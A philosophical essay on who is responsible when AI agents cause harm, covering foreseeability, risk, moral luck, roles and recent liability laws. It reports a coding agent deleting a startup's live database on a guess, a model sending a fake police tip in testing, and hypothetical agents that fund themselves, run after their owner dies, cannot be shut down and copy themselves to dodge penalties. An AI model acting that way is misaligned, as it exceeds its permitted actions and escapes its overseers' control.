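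The blog replies that nobody has complete knowledge of a robot, because teams build robots from parts that other teams made, and some software is opaque even to its makers. It adds that knowing how something works doesn't make a person responsible for what it does. For example, biologists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they are not responsible for what the worms do.

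The blog also points out that we could control animals far more tightly than we do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. We don't require dog owners to use similar implants, probably because it would be cruel. So how much control we expect of an owner depends partly on whether the instrument can suffer. If a coding agent can't suffer, its users don't have that reason to go without a stop button.

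The instrument view can hold whichever side of this dispute is right, because it applies to products as well as animals. A more practical difference between a dog and an AI system is that thousands of people may use copies of the same model with the same flaws.

### Whether an agent is worse than a random machine

Suppose someone can do a job with either a dog or a machine that behaves randomly, and each has a 5% chance of injuring an innocent bystander. The critic thinks there is no moral difference between the two that could affect who is responsible. If that is right, an officer whose artillery lands off target did the same thing as an officer whose weapon chose the wrong target itself, as long as the risk was the same. Sparrow therefore cannot hold the first officer responsible and excuse the second.

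An agent can be more dangerous than a random machine because it may find a way around obstacles. That makes its risk higher, but it doesn't answer the critic, whose claim is about equal risks. The difficulty is finding out whether two risks are equal. An engineer can calculate the odds for a machine that picks from a known list of movements. For an agent that invents its own steps, she may have only a rough estimate, and that uncertainty is itself a reason for more caution.

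Another objection is that a risk of being killed by a machine is worse than an equal risk of being killed by a person. Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to people should express an attitude towards them as persons, which a weapon that picks its own targets may not allow. Simpson and Müller reply that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, and that people get used to new technologies. Few people now think artillery is less respectful than hand-to-hand fighting. But people can also get used to things that are wrong, so familiarity alone doesn't answer the objection. The objection has little force outside deliberate killing, since the rental firms would probably have minded just as much if a random fault had deleted their bookings.

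### Two ways of being unforeseeable

The usual objection to the instrument view is that users and developers cannot foresee what an AI system will do. The critic distinguishes two possible meanings of this claim.

Calling a system unpredictable could mean that *nobody can predict its actions*. This is true of the best chess programs, because a person who could predict their moves would play as well as they do. It is harmless in chess, since no move injures anyone. But a commander acts recklessly if she sends out an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict whether or how it will carry out its task. She can't use the unpredictability as an excuse, because it is the reason she is responsible.

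It could instead mean that *nobody can rule out harm*, even from a normally reliable system. The developers of an automated car test it until they are reasonably confident in it, but some chance of a crash remains. A well-trained attack dog and most other useful instruments also carry some remaining risk. People who use an instrument knowing its risk will often be responsible if something goes wrong, depending on how large the risk was, how bad the harm was, and whether the makers met their own duties.

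Sometimes harm happens even though everyone took due care over a small risk. The critic calls this an accident for which nobody is responsible, not a responsibility gap. This is convincing about blame but less so about answerability, since the people who chose to run the risk may still owe the victim an explanation, as Kiener's blameless lorry driver does.

### Five harms in 50,000 tasks

What people can foresee also depends on how many times they run a risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in each task, and its users give it 50,000 tasks in a year. The expected number of harms is

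50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5.

If the tasks are independent, the chance of a year without serious harm is 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.67%. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore about 99.3%.

The developer cannot predict which task will go wrong, who will suffer or what the agent will do. But it would be absurd for a developer who knew these figures to say that *harm of this kind* was unforeseeable. This suggests that the knowledge condition requires Crane and others to foresee the kind of harm, not the particular act. If it required them to foresee the particular act, hardly anyone would be responsible for an accident, not even drivers who speed.

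On the same figures, a single user has less reason than the developer to expect harm. Suppose 200 companies each account for 250 of the tasks. Each company has only about a 2.5% chance of a serious harm that year, so its managers could sincerely expect none. The developer supplies all 200 companies and should expect several. Developers therefore often have a stronger duty to investigate, even if no user is careless.

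The 99.3% figure is correct only if tasks fail independently, which may be false for copies of one model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that causes harm in one task out of 1,000, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. The expected number of harms is still five, but there is a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of about 50 harms. A first year without harm would then be good evidence that the model is safe, but a single serious incident would be a reason to stop and look for the flaw.

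### When imposing a risk is wrong

Whether someone is to blame for harm they expected depends on whether the risk was justified. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and most of us think they may still sell them. A person is *reckless* if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and *negligent* if they miss an unjustified risk that reasonable care would have revealed.

Suppose each of the five expected harms would cost its victims $40,000, and a $30,000 confirmation step would prevent four of them. Leaving the step out saves the developer $30,000 but costs other people an expected $160,000. A developer who knows this and leaves it out anyway is reckless. One who never looked into it is negligent if a reasonable developer would have.

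Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. It depends on what the system is worth, what greater reliability would cost, how bad its failures are and who suffers from them. Their main example is a bridge that must carry vehicles of up to five tons:

- If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the official who inspected it too.
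- If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame.
- If it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. A stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. When one patient, Andy, hallucinates, the company needs to know how many others have. Simpson and Müller hold that if the rate is within the limit, the company is still responsible for Andy's hallucinations and may owe him compensation, but is not to blame. An AI agent is more like the drug than the bridge, so its maker's duties must include counting failures.

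A policy can reduce the total harm by moving it onto a few people, so adding up harms and benefits does not settle whether a risk is justified. Simpson and Müller compare several policies for a population of 20 million, including two from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
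| Raise the risk for some | 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people, 1 in 19 million for the rest | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Raising the risk for some people would save nine more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it would make a million people five times less safe than before, and they could reasonably object. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but everybody is safer than before, so it is acceptable if quartering everyone's risk isn't possible.

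Simpson and Müller use this to set two conditions for autonomous weapons. Civilians on the other side must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. A weapon that met both conditions might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. They accept that nobody might be to blame for those deaths, which they call a blameworthiness gap, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. Sparrow would reply that we owe the relatives someone to hold responsible. The disagreement is now about whether a fair reduction in risk is enough to justify a killing that nobody can be blamed for, rather than about what anyone controlled or foresaw.

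Applying the conditions to PocketOS would mean comparing the agent with an employee who had the same access, but no account of the deletion includes figures for that comparison. The condition on feasibility is more informative, because Railway began delaying deletions soon afterwards, which strongly suggests that it could have cut the risk earlier at little cost. Still, it would be too demanding to require every business to make its software as safe as is technologically feasible, whatever the cost, and the bridge builders don't have to meet that standard.

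### The unlucky user

Even justified risks harm some people, and someone must bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. An obvious alternative is to hold the user responsible for whatever the system does while she is using it.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that it would be unfair to hold one passenger responsible for a death that her autonomous car causes. They imagine a car whose passenger has no duty to intervene and perhaps no means of doing so. If it kills a pedestrian, she has merely been unlucky, since she has done nothing that other passengers don't do every day. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do hold her responsible for taking the risk of using a car that she knew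 might hurt someone, but every other user took that risk too. They conclude that all users should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance travelled.

In the example of the 200 companies, the five expected harms cost $200,000 in total. If each unlucky user pays, about five companies pay $40,000 each and the others pay nothing. If all users share the cost, each company pays $1,000, or $4 per task.

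Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument depends on rejecting *moral luck*, the idea that luck can affect how much blame people deserve. Nagel defends this idea with the case of a driver who kills a child running into the road. If he was driving carefully, he will feel terrible but has nothing to blame himself for. If he was going ten miles an hour too fast and could otherwise have stopped, he is greatly to blame, though he would have been only slightly to blame if no child had appeared.

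Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because all drivers knowingly put others at risk, often unnecessarily. On Nagel's view, luck would then increase the blame of even the most careful driver, which few people accept. They also find it absurd that luck should make no difference to a perfect driver's blame but an enormous difference to the blame of a driver who is very slightly at fault.

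Nagel's defenders could avoid the sudden jump by saying that bad luck increases blame in proportion to the fault, so it adds only a little when the fault is tiny. This still implies that two equally careless drivers can deserve different amounts of blame. A more moderate position is that both deserve the same blame for their carelessness, but only the one who hit the child owes the parents an explanation. That would account for much of the difference we feel between them.

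Sharing the cost is fair only if users create similar risks. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin limit the scheme to well-maintained, up-to-date cars that nobody has tampered with. The risks from using AI agents vary much more, since one company may confine its agent to a test folder while another gives it access to passwords. An insurer could charge the second company more, but if that company was reckless, it should not be able to pass the whole cost to careful users. Nor should the scheme protect a manufacturer that sells a product it knows to be defective. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin mention the Pinto, which Ford sold despite knowing about major safety defects because it considered them too expensive to fix.

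### Agents that run for weeks and set their own subtasks

People typically stay near an instrument and use it briefly, but an AI agent may work for weeks after a single instruction. The person who gave the instruction is still using the agent throughout, just as someone who leaves a guard dog in a warehouse for three weeks is using the dog the whole time. But the longer the agent will run, the more risk the user takes by starting it. If it completes 400 tasks a day for 21 days, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm in each, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 57%. Someone who would be justified in running the agent for an afternoon may be reckless to leave it running unattended for three weeks.

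Running an agent for a long time also creates a duty to check on it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. No operator was paying attention to the agent during that time, but OpenAI was clearly still using it for its own purposes. Its failure to notice is more plausibly a further fault than an excuse.

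Cases where the agent carries out a subtask that nobody specified are harder. If an agent looks up a password to finish the job its user gave it, the user is still using it as a means to her end, just as a shepherd uses a dog that decides for itself which way to run. But if the agent does something that doesn't serve her end, it is odd to say that she used it to do that. Similarly, if a police dog bites a passer-by while its handler is using it for something else, the handler is responsible because he exposed the passer-by to that risk, not because he used the dog to bite. In such cases, the user's responsibility depends on the risk she imposed, and therefore on whether she should have known that the agent might stray in that way.

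Simpson and Müller conjecture that engineers and operators may lose the influence that responsibility requires once a system can choose its ultimate goals and not just its subtasks, much as parents eventually stop being responsible for their children. This fits awkwardly with their claim that Kony remains responsible even though the children he armed could have wants of their own. Perhaps a system's ability to change its goals matters less than whether someone armed it and sent it out knowing that it could change them.

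### Agents that nobody operates

Some future agents may have no user. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. They argue that the tool model fails in this case. That model divides responsibility between operator and manufacturer, as Matthias does for ordinary machines, but the agent has no operator, and its manufacturer may be a loose network of programmers whom nobody can identify.

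They argue that requiring every agent to have a registered owner or guardian would not be enough, because owners can die, hide behind shell companies, or claim they could not have foreseen what the agent did. They propose giving some agents limited legal personhood, which they understand as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers because doing so is useful. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did, even if its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

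The tool model that Leibo and colleagues reject is narrower than the instrument view. A soldier who buries a landmine is responsible if it kills a farmer 30 years later, even though nobody has operated it since, because he imposed the risk when he buried it. Likewise, whoever released an agent that could fund itself and that nobody could switch off imposed a risk on everyone it might later harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a machine without operators still has enablers who can be to blame. They add that people who set up a machine to escape blame are to blame for that reason.

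This answers a question about who is responsible, while Leibo and colleagues are mainly asking whom we can hold to account now. A dead owner may deserve blame, but she can't explain anything or pay anyone. Seizing the agent's money might then be the only way to compensate its victims. Holding her responsible still makes a difference to the people who build the next agent, though Leibo and colleagues, as pragmatists, might say that a responsible person whom nobody can reach makes no practical difference. If courts only ever pursued the agents, careless makers would have little to fear. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might avoid a penalty by copying itself and taking on a new identity.

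Their hardest case is an agent that starts out useful and harmless. People come to trust it to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner dies, but then the world changes and its rulings begin to do damage. These people are still using it as an instrument, so they have a duty to notice when it stops being safe. If nobody relied on it any more and its maker had taken every reasonable precaution, the critic would have to call the harm an accident. But a maker who built an agent to run indefinitely without an owner, and gave nobody a way to shut it down, would find it hard to show that they had taken every reasonable precaution.

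## Roles, ownership and taking responsibility without control

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that people sometimes have to take responsibility for what someone else did, even though they are not at fault. Goetze's example is a child who angrily pours hot gravy into her cousin's lap at a family dinner. Her parents did nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

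If someone's relation to an AI system were enough like a parent's relation to a child, that person would have to answer for the system's harms even after taking every reasonable precaution. Norms of care don't explain that responsibility, because people are responsible under them only when they break them.

### Parents, employers and owners

Being a parent mainly makes someone answerable for what the child does. The parents owe the cousin an apology, but we blame them only if they brought the child up badly or ignored a warning sign. Laws differ on whether parents must also pay. French law makes them liable even if they were careful, whereas English law generally makes them liable only if they were careless themselves. Parents don't profit from a child's tantrums, so the best reason for holding them answerable is their authority. They decide where the child goes and how to discipline her,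 and other people have to leave that to them.

Employing someone mainly makes a company liable for the harm they cause at work, and it can be liable without being to blame. If a delivery driver daydreams and hits a cyclist, many legal systems require his employer to pay, even if the company trained and supervised him well. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. Its defenders say the company should bear the cost of such accidents because it profits from the deliveries and can prevent some of the accidents, for instance by setting easier schedules.

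Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for the errors of the writers it employs, so excusing it when a machine makes the same errors would reward it for replacing them. One obstacle is that vicarious liability normally makes an employer answer for a wrong its employee committed, such as a driver's negligence. An AI system that isn't a moral agent can't be negligent, so there is no wrong for the company to answer for. A court could get around this with an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin propose, judging an AI agent that deleted a live database on a guess as it would judge a human employee, who would certainly have been negligent.

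Owning an animal can also make a person liable for the harm it does, sometimes regardless of fault. A farmer may have to pay for crops that her cows trample, even if her fences were sound. She keeps the cows for her own benefit, and she is best placed to contain them.

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers that draws on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

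- A *Pomeranian* is a low-risk system with an owner, such as the New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city has to correct the mistakes and compensate anyone they harm.
- A *pit bull* is dangerous but still has an owner, like a system that helps to decide which emergency patients to treat first.
- A *fox* is a low-risk system without an owner, such as an openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified.
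- A *wolf* is dangerous and has no owner. An example would be a network of agents that earns its own money and creates more agents.

Ownership identifies a responsible party for the Pomeranian and the pit bull, but not for the fox or the wolf, and the wolf is the case where people most fear a responsibility gap. The creator of a fox could still be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, but that liability would be based on fault.

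Van de Poel and Sand conclude that a person can be liable for a harm they could not control, as long as they can now do something to put it right. They reason from cases like that of a man who has a seizure and slaps the friend he is talking to. She can reasonably ask why he did it, even though his answer will show that he isn't to blame. If she is badly hurt, he ought to call a doctor once he has recovered. In the same way, the delivery company can pay the cyclist even though it could not have stopped its driver daydreaming.

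The reasons that make these relations fair can point to different people. If the reason is profit, Cursor and Anthropic should answer for the deletion at PocketOS along with PocketOS itself, since all three stood to gain from the agent's work. If it is the ability to prevent harm, Railway is a strong candidate, because delaying the deletion would have saved the volume whatever the agent did. If it is authority, Crane is the obvious choice, having given the agent its task. Calling someone the "owner" of an agent therefore doesn't explain why they are responsible until we know which of these reasons applies.

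### Moral entanglement

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system does harm, but thinks that the people who built it must still take responsibility. The reason is *moral entanglement*, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and someone or something else's begins. For example, parents shape how their child behaves. An engineer also shapes how a system behaves when she chooses its training data, sets the rewards it learns from and decides when its training is complete, even if she could not have predicted what it would do later.

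For Goetze, taking responsibility means taking on some of the duties that a person at fault would have. If an autonomous drone kills a child, its developers might owe the family an apology, compensation and an account of what happened. They should also change the system, or perhaps give up military work. Developers can also take some credit when a system does good, much as parents can be proud of their children.

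Strong entanglements create an obligation to take responsibility, while weak ones create only a reason to. Goetze measures their strength by how important the connection is to a person's identity. This explains why a parent usually owes more for a child's behaviour than a citizen does for a war crime by her country. But it also implies, oddly, that if two engineers write equal parts of the same program, the one who lives for her work owes the victims more than the one who cares only about his salary. A father surely doesn't owe a smaller apology for his child's behaviour because he never took much interest in being a father.

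Unclear boundaries probably aren't what makes the parents answerable, either. If they had adopted the child only a week earlier, her temper would clearly not be their doing, but they should still apologise. Goetze gives another reason for choosing computing professionals: they are in the best position to foresee a system's harms and correct it afterwards. That seems a better reason, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the job. It won't always apply to engineers, though, since sometimes only a manager can take a system out of use.

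### Accepting blame in advance

Sparrow thought it unfair to hold an officer responsible for the choices of a machine she did not control. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that it is fair if she freely agreed to it beforehand. They propose that a general or a president write a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. This would be a condition of holding the office, and the officeholder would receive its prestige in return.

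On this view, the link between the person who takes responsibility and the harm would be a matter of agreement rather than causation, like the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs. She would be like a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions as part of the job.

The proposal has the advantage of identifying a responsible person before any harm happens and giving her a strong motive to have the weapons tested. If nobody is willing to sign, Champagne and Tonkens think the weapons should not be used.

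However, being willing to take the blame for something doesn't make a person blameworthy. If an innocent man confesses to his brother's burglary, he doesn't become guilty when the police accept his confession. Maximilian Kiener uses a dilemma to argue that the commander's signature likewise makes no difference to whether she deserves blame. If she was careless in deploying the weapons, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything, and if she was not at fault, signing doesn't change that.

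Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to strict liability, which exists in criminal law too. Kiener answers that strict liability offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, and that the burden usually falls on whoever benefits from the dangerous activity. Killing soldiers who have surrendered is not a minor offence, and the commander isn't the weapon's main beneficiary. It would be fairer if she could refuse to accept liability, but then there might be nobody to hold responsible. This is less of a problem for Champagne and Tonkens than Kiener suggests, as long as armed forces don't use the weapons when nobody accepts liability.

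Agreement in advance works much better as a basis for liability to pay. A woman who guarantees her friend's loan owes the bank money if he defaults, though she has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a government could bind itself to compensate the families of anyone its weapons killed unlawfully, but this would not give the relatives in Sparrow's example anyone to condemn.

### Becoming answerable by saying so

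In a book on Williams's lorry driver and the ethics of AI, Kiener (2025) treats taking responsibility as a possible *normative power*, an ability to change what people owe each other simply by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is a familiar example. If you promise to help a friend move house, you owe him your help unless he releases you. Kiener thinks that people involved in an AI system's harm can make themselves answerable for it in much the same way, though this does not make them blameworthy.

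The argument builds on David Owens's theory that we can bind ourselves by promising because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in somebody *owing* them an explanation. If no one owes them one, their injury seems like a natural misfortune or a matter for an insurance company. A victim who can choose whether to demand an explanation has some say in what happens next.

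Only someone who took part in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the deletion at PocketOS, the rental firms would be puzzled or insulted. People can take responsibility before or after the harm, and Kiener thinks they may be obliged to if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. Organisations could also make taking responsibility a condition of certain jobs. This is less objectionable than making blame a condition, because having to explain yourself is a much lighter burden.

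It isn't obvious why victims need a declaration, since if the rental firms badly need an explanation, whoever can provide it should arguably do so anyway. Kiener replies that an explanation someone gives out of kindness differs from one they owe, and that only someone who is responsible can give a real apology.

A further difficulty is that Kiener also holds the blameless lorry driver answerable, though the driver has declared nothing. If causing the child's death is enough to make him answerable, Crane and Railway may have been answerable as soon as the volume disappeared. Declaring themselves answerable would then add little, except that it could show victims whom to turn to, which is useful if responsibility for AI harms is as abundant as Kiener believes.

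### Taking responsibility first and seeking control afterwards

People also take responsibility for things that haven't happened yet. The director of a bus company is responsible for her passengers' safety in this forward-looking sense. She has to hire qualified drivers, have the buses inspected and fix whatever stops working. She doesn't have to prevent every accident, and she may have done her job properly even if a storm blows a bus off the road.

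Normally we give this kind of responsibility only to people who already have enough control to carry it out, but sometimes people take it on before they have that control. In an example from van de Poel and Sand, a woman worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits or road design. It would be unreasonable to assign her responsibility for making the streets safer, but she can choose to take it on, and then organise her neighbours or run for the city council to get the power she needs. Van de Poel and Sand think this is reasonable if she has good grounds to believe she can find a workable solution and gain enough control to see it through.

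Something similar could happen at a company whose employees have started using coding agents without any plan. An engineer might volunteer to make sure that no agent can reach live data, though she doesn't yet have permission to change anyone's access. Volunteering gives her a duty to work on the problem. She isn't to blame if an agent deletes a database the next morning, but she may well be if she does nothing for six months and an agent then deletes it, because other people probably stopped looking for a solution when she volunteered.

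Taking on such a task is usually praiseworthy rather than required. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it can become a duty if the problem is serious or urgent, if the person is unusually able to solve it, or if she already has some connection to it. A company that has just released a powerful agent could meet all these conditions. But taking more control can interfere with other duties or create new dangers. For example, a second agent installed to supervise the first could also cause harm.

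### Handing the role to someone weak

If people can become responsible by accepting a role, powerful companies have a motive to give the role to someone who can't refuse it. Champagne and Tonkens say that if a person is forced to sign, whoever forced them is responsible instead. But pressure is usually more subtle. A junior employee may agree to be the "owner" of an agent because she needs the job, and a customer may accept the losses it causes by clicking to agree to terms he hasn't read. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

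Making a powerful person responsible for an AI system doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished if it causes harm. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake but punished nobody. A general who expects similar treatment risks very little by agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever an AI system does.

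For the role to be fair, the person who holds it needs the same power and information as any supervisor, and a real chance to say no. An employee with the title but not the power would be another moral crumple zone. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains similar requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code requires them to specify who oversees, owns, monitors and checks serious risks, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

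### Which relations the law selects

Courts and legislatures have long had to decide who answers for things that act by themselves, so their rules are evidence of which relations to such things people consider a fair basis for liability. But these rules can't show who is morally responsible. A legislature may make manufacturers pay because they are easy to find and can buy insurance, neither of which makes them blameworthy. Goetze adds that laws differ between countries and can be unjust, and that holding someone strictly liable doesn't settle whether we should think any worse of them.

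The new EU rules on product liability apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a company releases an agent on 8 December and an identical one on 10 December, only the second falls under the new rules, but the company's moral responsibility is the same for both.

California's Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), describes AI systems as tools that people use. The bill's author also argued that companies that benefit from AI should be responsible for its harms. People give the same reason for making employers pay for harm their employees cause.

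The California law prevents defendants from using the AI system's choice as an excuse by itself, but it does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. Courts consider foreseeability in each case.

European Union member states must put Directive 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but it will not be liable for lost money. The rental firms could not have used the directive to recover a lost weekend's income. The agent must also be defective, which roughly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. The European Commission says in *Liability for defective products* that such rules aim for a fair balance between consumers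 and producers. Under these rules, the company is responsible because it supplied the product, whether or not it controlled what the agent did on the day.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while an authorised car drives itself. A company that has accepted the role of "authorised self-driving entity" must answer to regulators for how the car drives. The person in the seat still has duties, such as taking over when the car properly signals them to. The government has planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

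This is quite close to what Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because a company must take on the role before a car can drive itself under the Act. The company must also be of good repute, financially sound and able to carry out its duties, so a manufacturer can't give the role to a penniless subsidiary. The Act does not make the company blameworthy for crashes that it could not have prevented.

In June 2026 a court in Germany held Google liable for the summaries that its AI system writes above search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and described the summaries as an expression of Google's business activities. Schneier compares Google to a newspaper, which decides what to print, rather than a phone company, which only carries what other people say. The ruling may not be final, since Schneier discusses what would follow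 "if" it holds.

The ruling also shows that being liable for words can be different from meaning them. Google's system falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he has sued the company in Ontario. Presumably nobody at Google wrote or believed the claim. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a statement or promise commits someone to the listener, and that treating a chatbot as a proxy for a person or company doesn't explain who is committed. A court can make Google pay without settling who that is.

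An earlier Canadian case relied on a less demanding idea, that of fault. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist, and in 2024 the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal replied that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

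| Rule | Who answers | Main relation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the system, if another legal ground applies | Use as an instrument | In force since January |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The producer, including a company that sells under its own brand | Supplying a defective product | Applies from 9 December |
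| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company | A role accepted in advance | Passed in 2024, not fully in force |
| German ruling on Google | The company that publishes the summaries | Making them part of its business | Decided in June |

European politicians disagree about whether these rules are enough. The EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for such a law. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers were split on the question in October.

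### The American dispute over agents that act alone

In the United States, the dispute in autumn 2026 was over whether existing law covers AI agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that liability law would keep companies careful better than new regulations would. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted this. The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it would be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, shares Krook's worry that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable.

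Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this goes further than the existing law he was defending, under which developers can often avoid liability by showing they took reasonable care.

In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so liability would still depend on fault. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, like the farmer with sound fences. But Weil is worried about crimes, and neither proposal would show that a careful developer deserves the blame we give to a hacker.

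The government has also asked companies for something closer to answerability. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". A company can report an incident and repair the harm before a court decides whether it is liable.

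## When several people qualify, or no one does

The seven relations can point to different people even when everyone agrees about what happened. The table applies them to the deletion of PocketOS's live database. "Control" here means power over whether the deletion went through.

| Party | Cause | Control | Supervision | Intention | Acting together | Instrument and risk | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
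| Crane (user) | Strong | Weak | Unknown | Absent | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Strong | Weak | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Strong | Strong |
| Cursor (developer of the tool) | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Weak |
| Anthropic (developer of the model) | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Weak |
| Railway (host of the data) | Strong | Strong | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong | Strong |

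Crane's row shows that a person can be causally close to a harm and have little control over it. He gave the agent its task, and the accounts mention no other human decision between that and the deletion. But he didn't choose the command and could hardly have stopped it within nine seconds. Railway's engineers probably knew nothing about the task, yet they had built an interface that would wipe a live volume on a single request.

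Someone who thinks deciding whether to run the agent is enough control would mark Crane's cell "strong". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* supports this by reporting that PocketOS let the agent work on live infrastructure. Crane instead describes a task in the staging environment. Both could be accurate, since the task was in staging but the token reached the live system.

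Cursor and Anthropic get "weak" for causation because another tool or model might have done the same. Their risk cells are "unknown" because the accounts don't establish what precautions would have been reasonable for them. PocketOS has a strong role because its customers depended on it. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* mentions some customers who had subscribed for five years and could not operate without it. PocketOS's row is nearly the same as Crane's because he runs the company. At a larger firm, an engineer might have started the agent while a manager decided which passwords it could reach.

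People who agree on every cell can still disagree about who is responsible. If only control matters, Railway is responsible. If any strong relation is enough, Crane, PocketOS and Railway all are. If a person needs both control and knowledge, perhaps nobody is, since Crane says he didn't know what the token could do and Railway didn't know where he kept it. The relations may also support different kinds of responsibility, in which case there is no need to choose one column.

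### Responsibility abundance

Kiener argues that when an AI system does harm, there are usually many responsible people. The responsibility he has in mind is answerability. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if:

1. they caused it or contributed to it; and
2. they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault. The blameless lorry driver meets both, because he hit the child and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against accidents.

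Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution, but they failed, so the next best thing he can do is face the parents, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener presents answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

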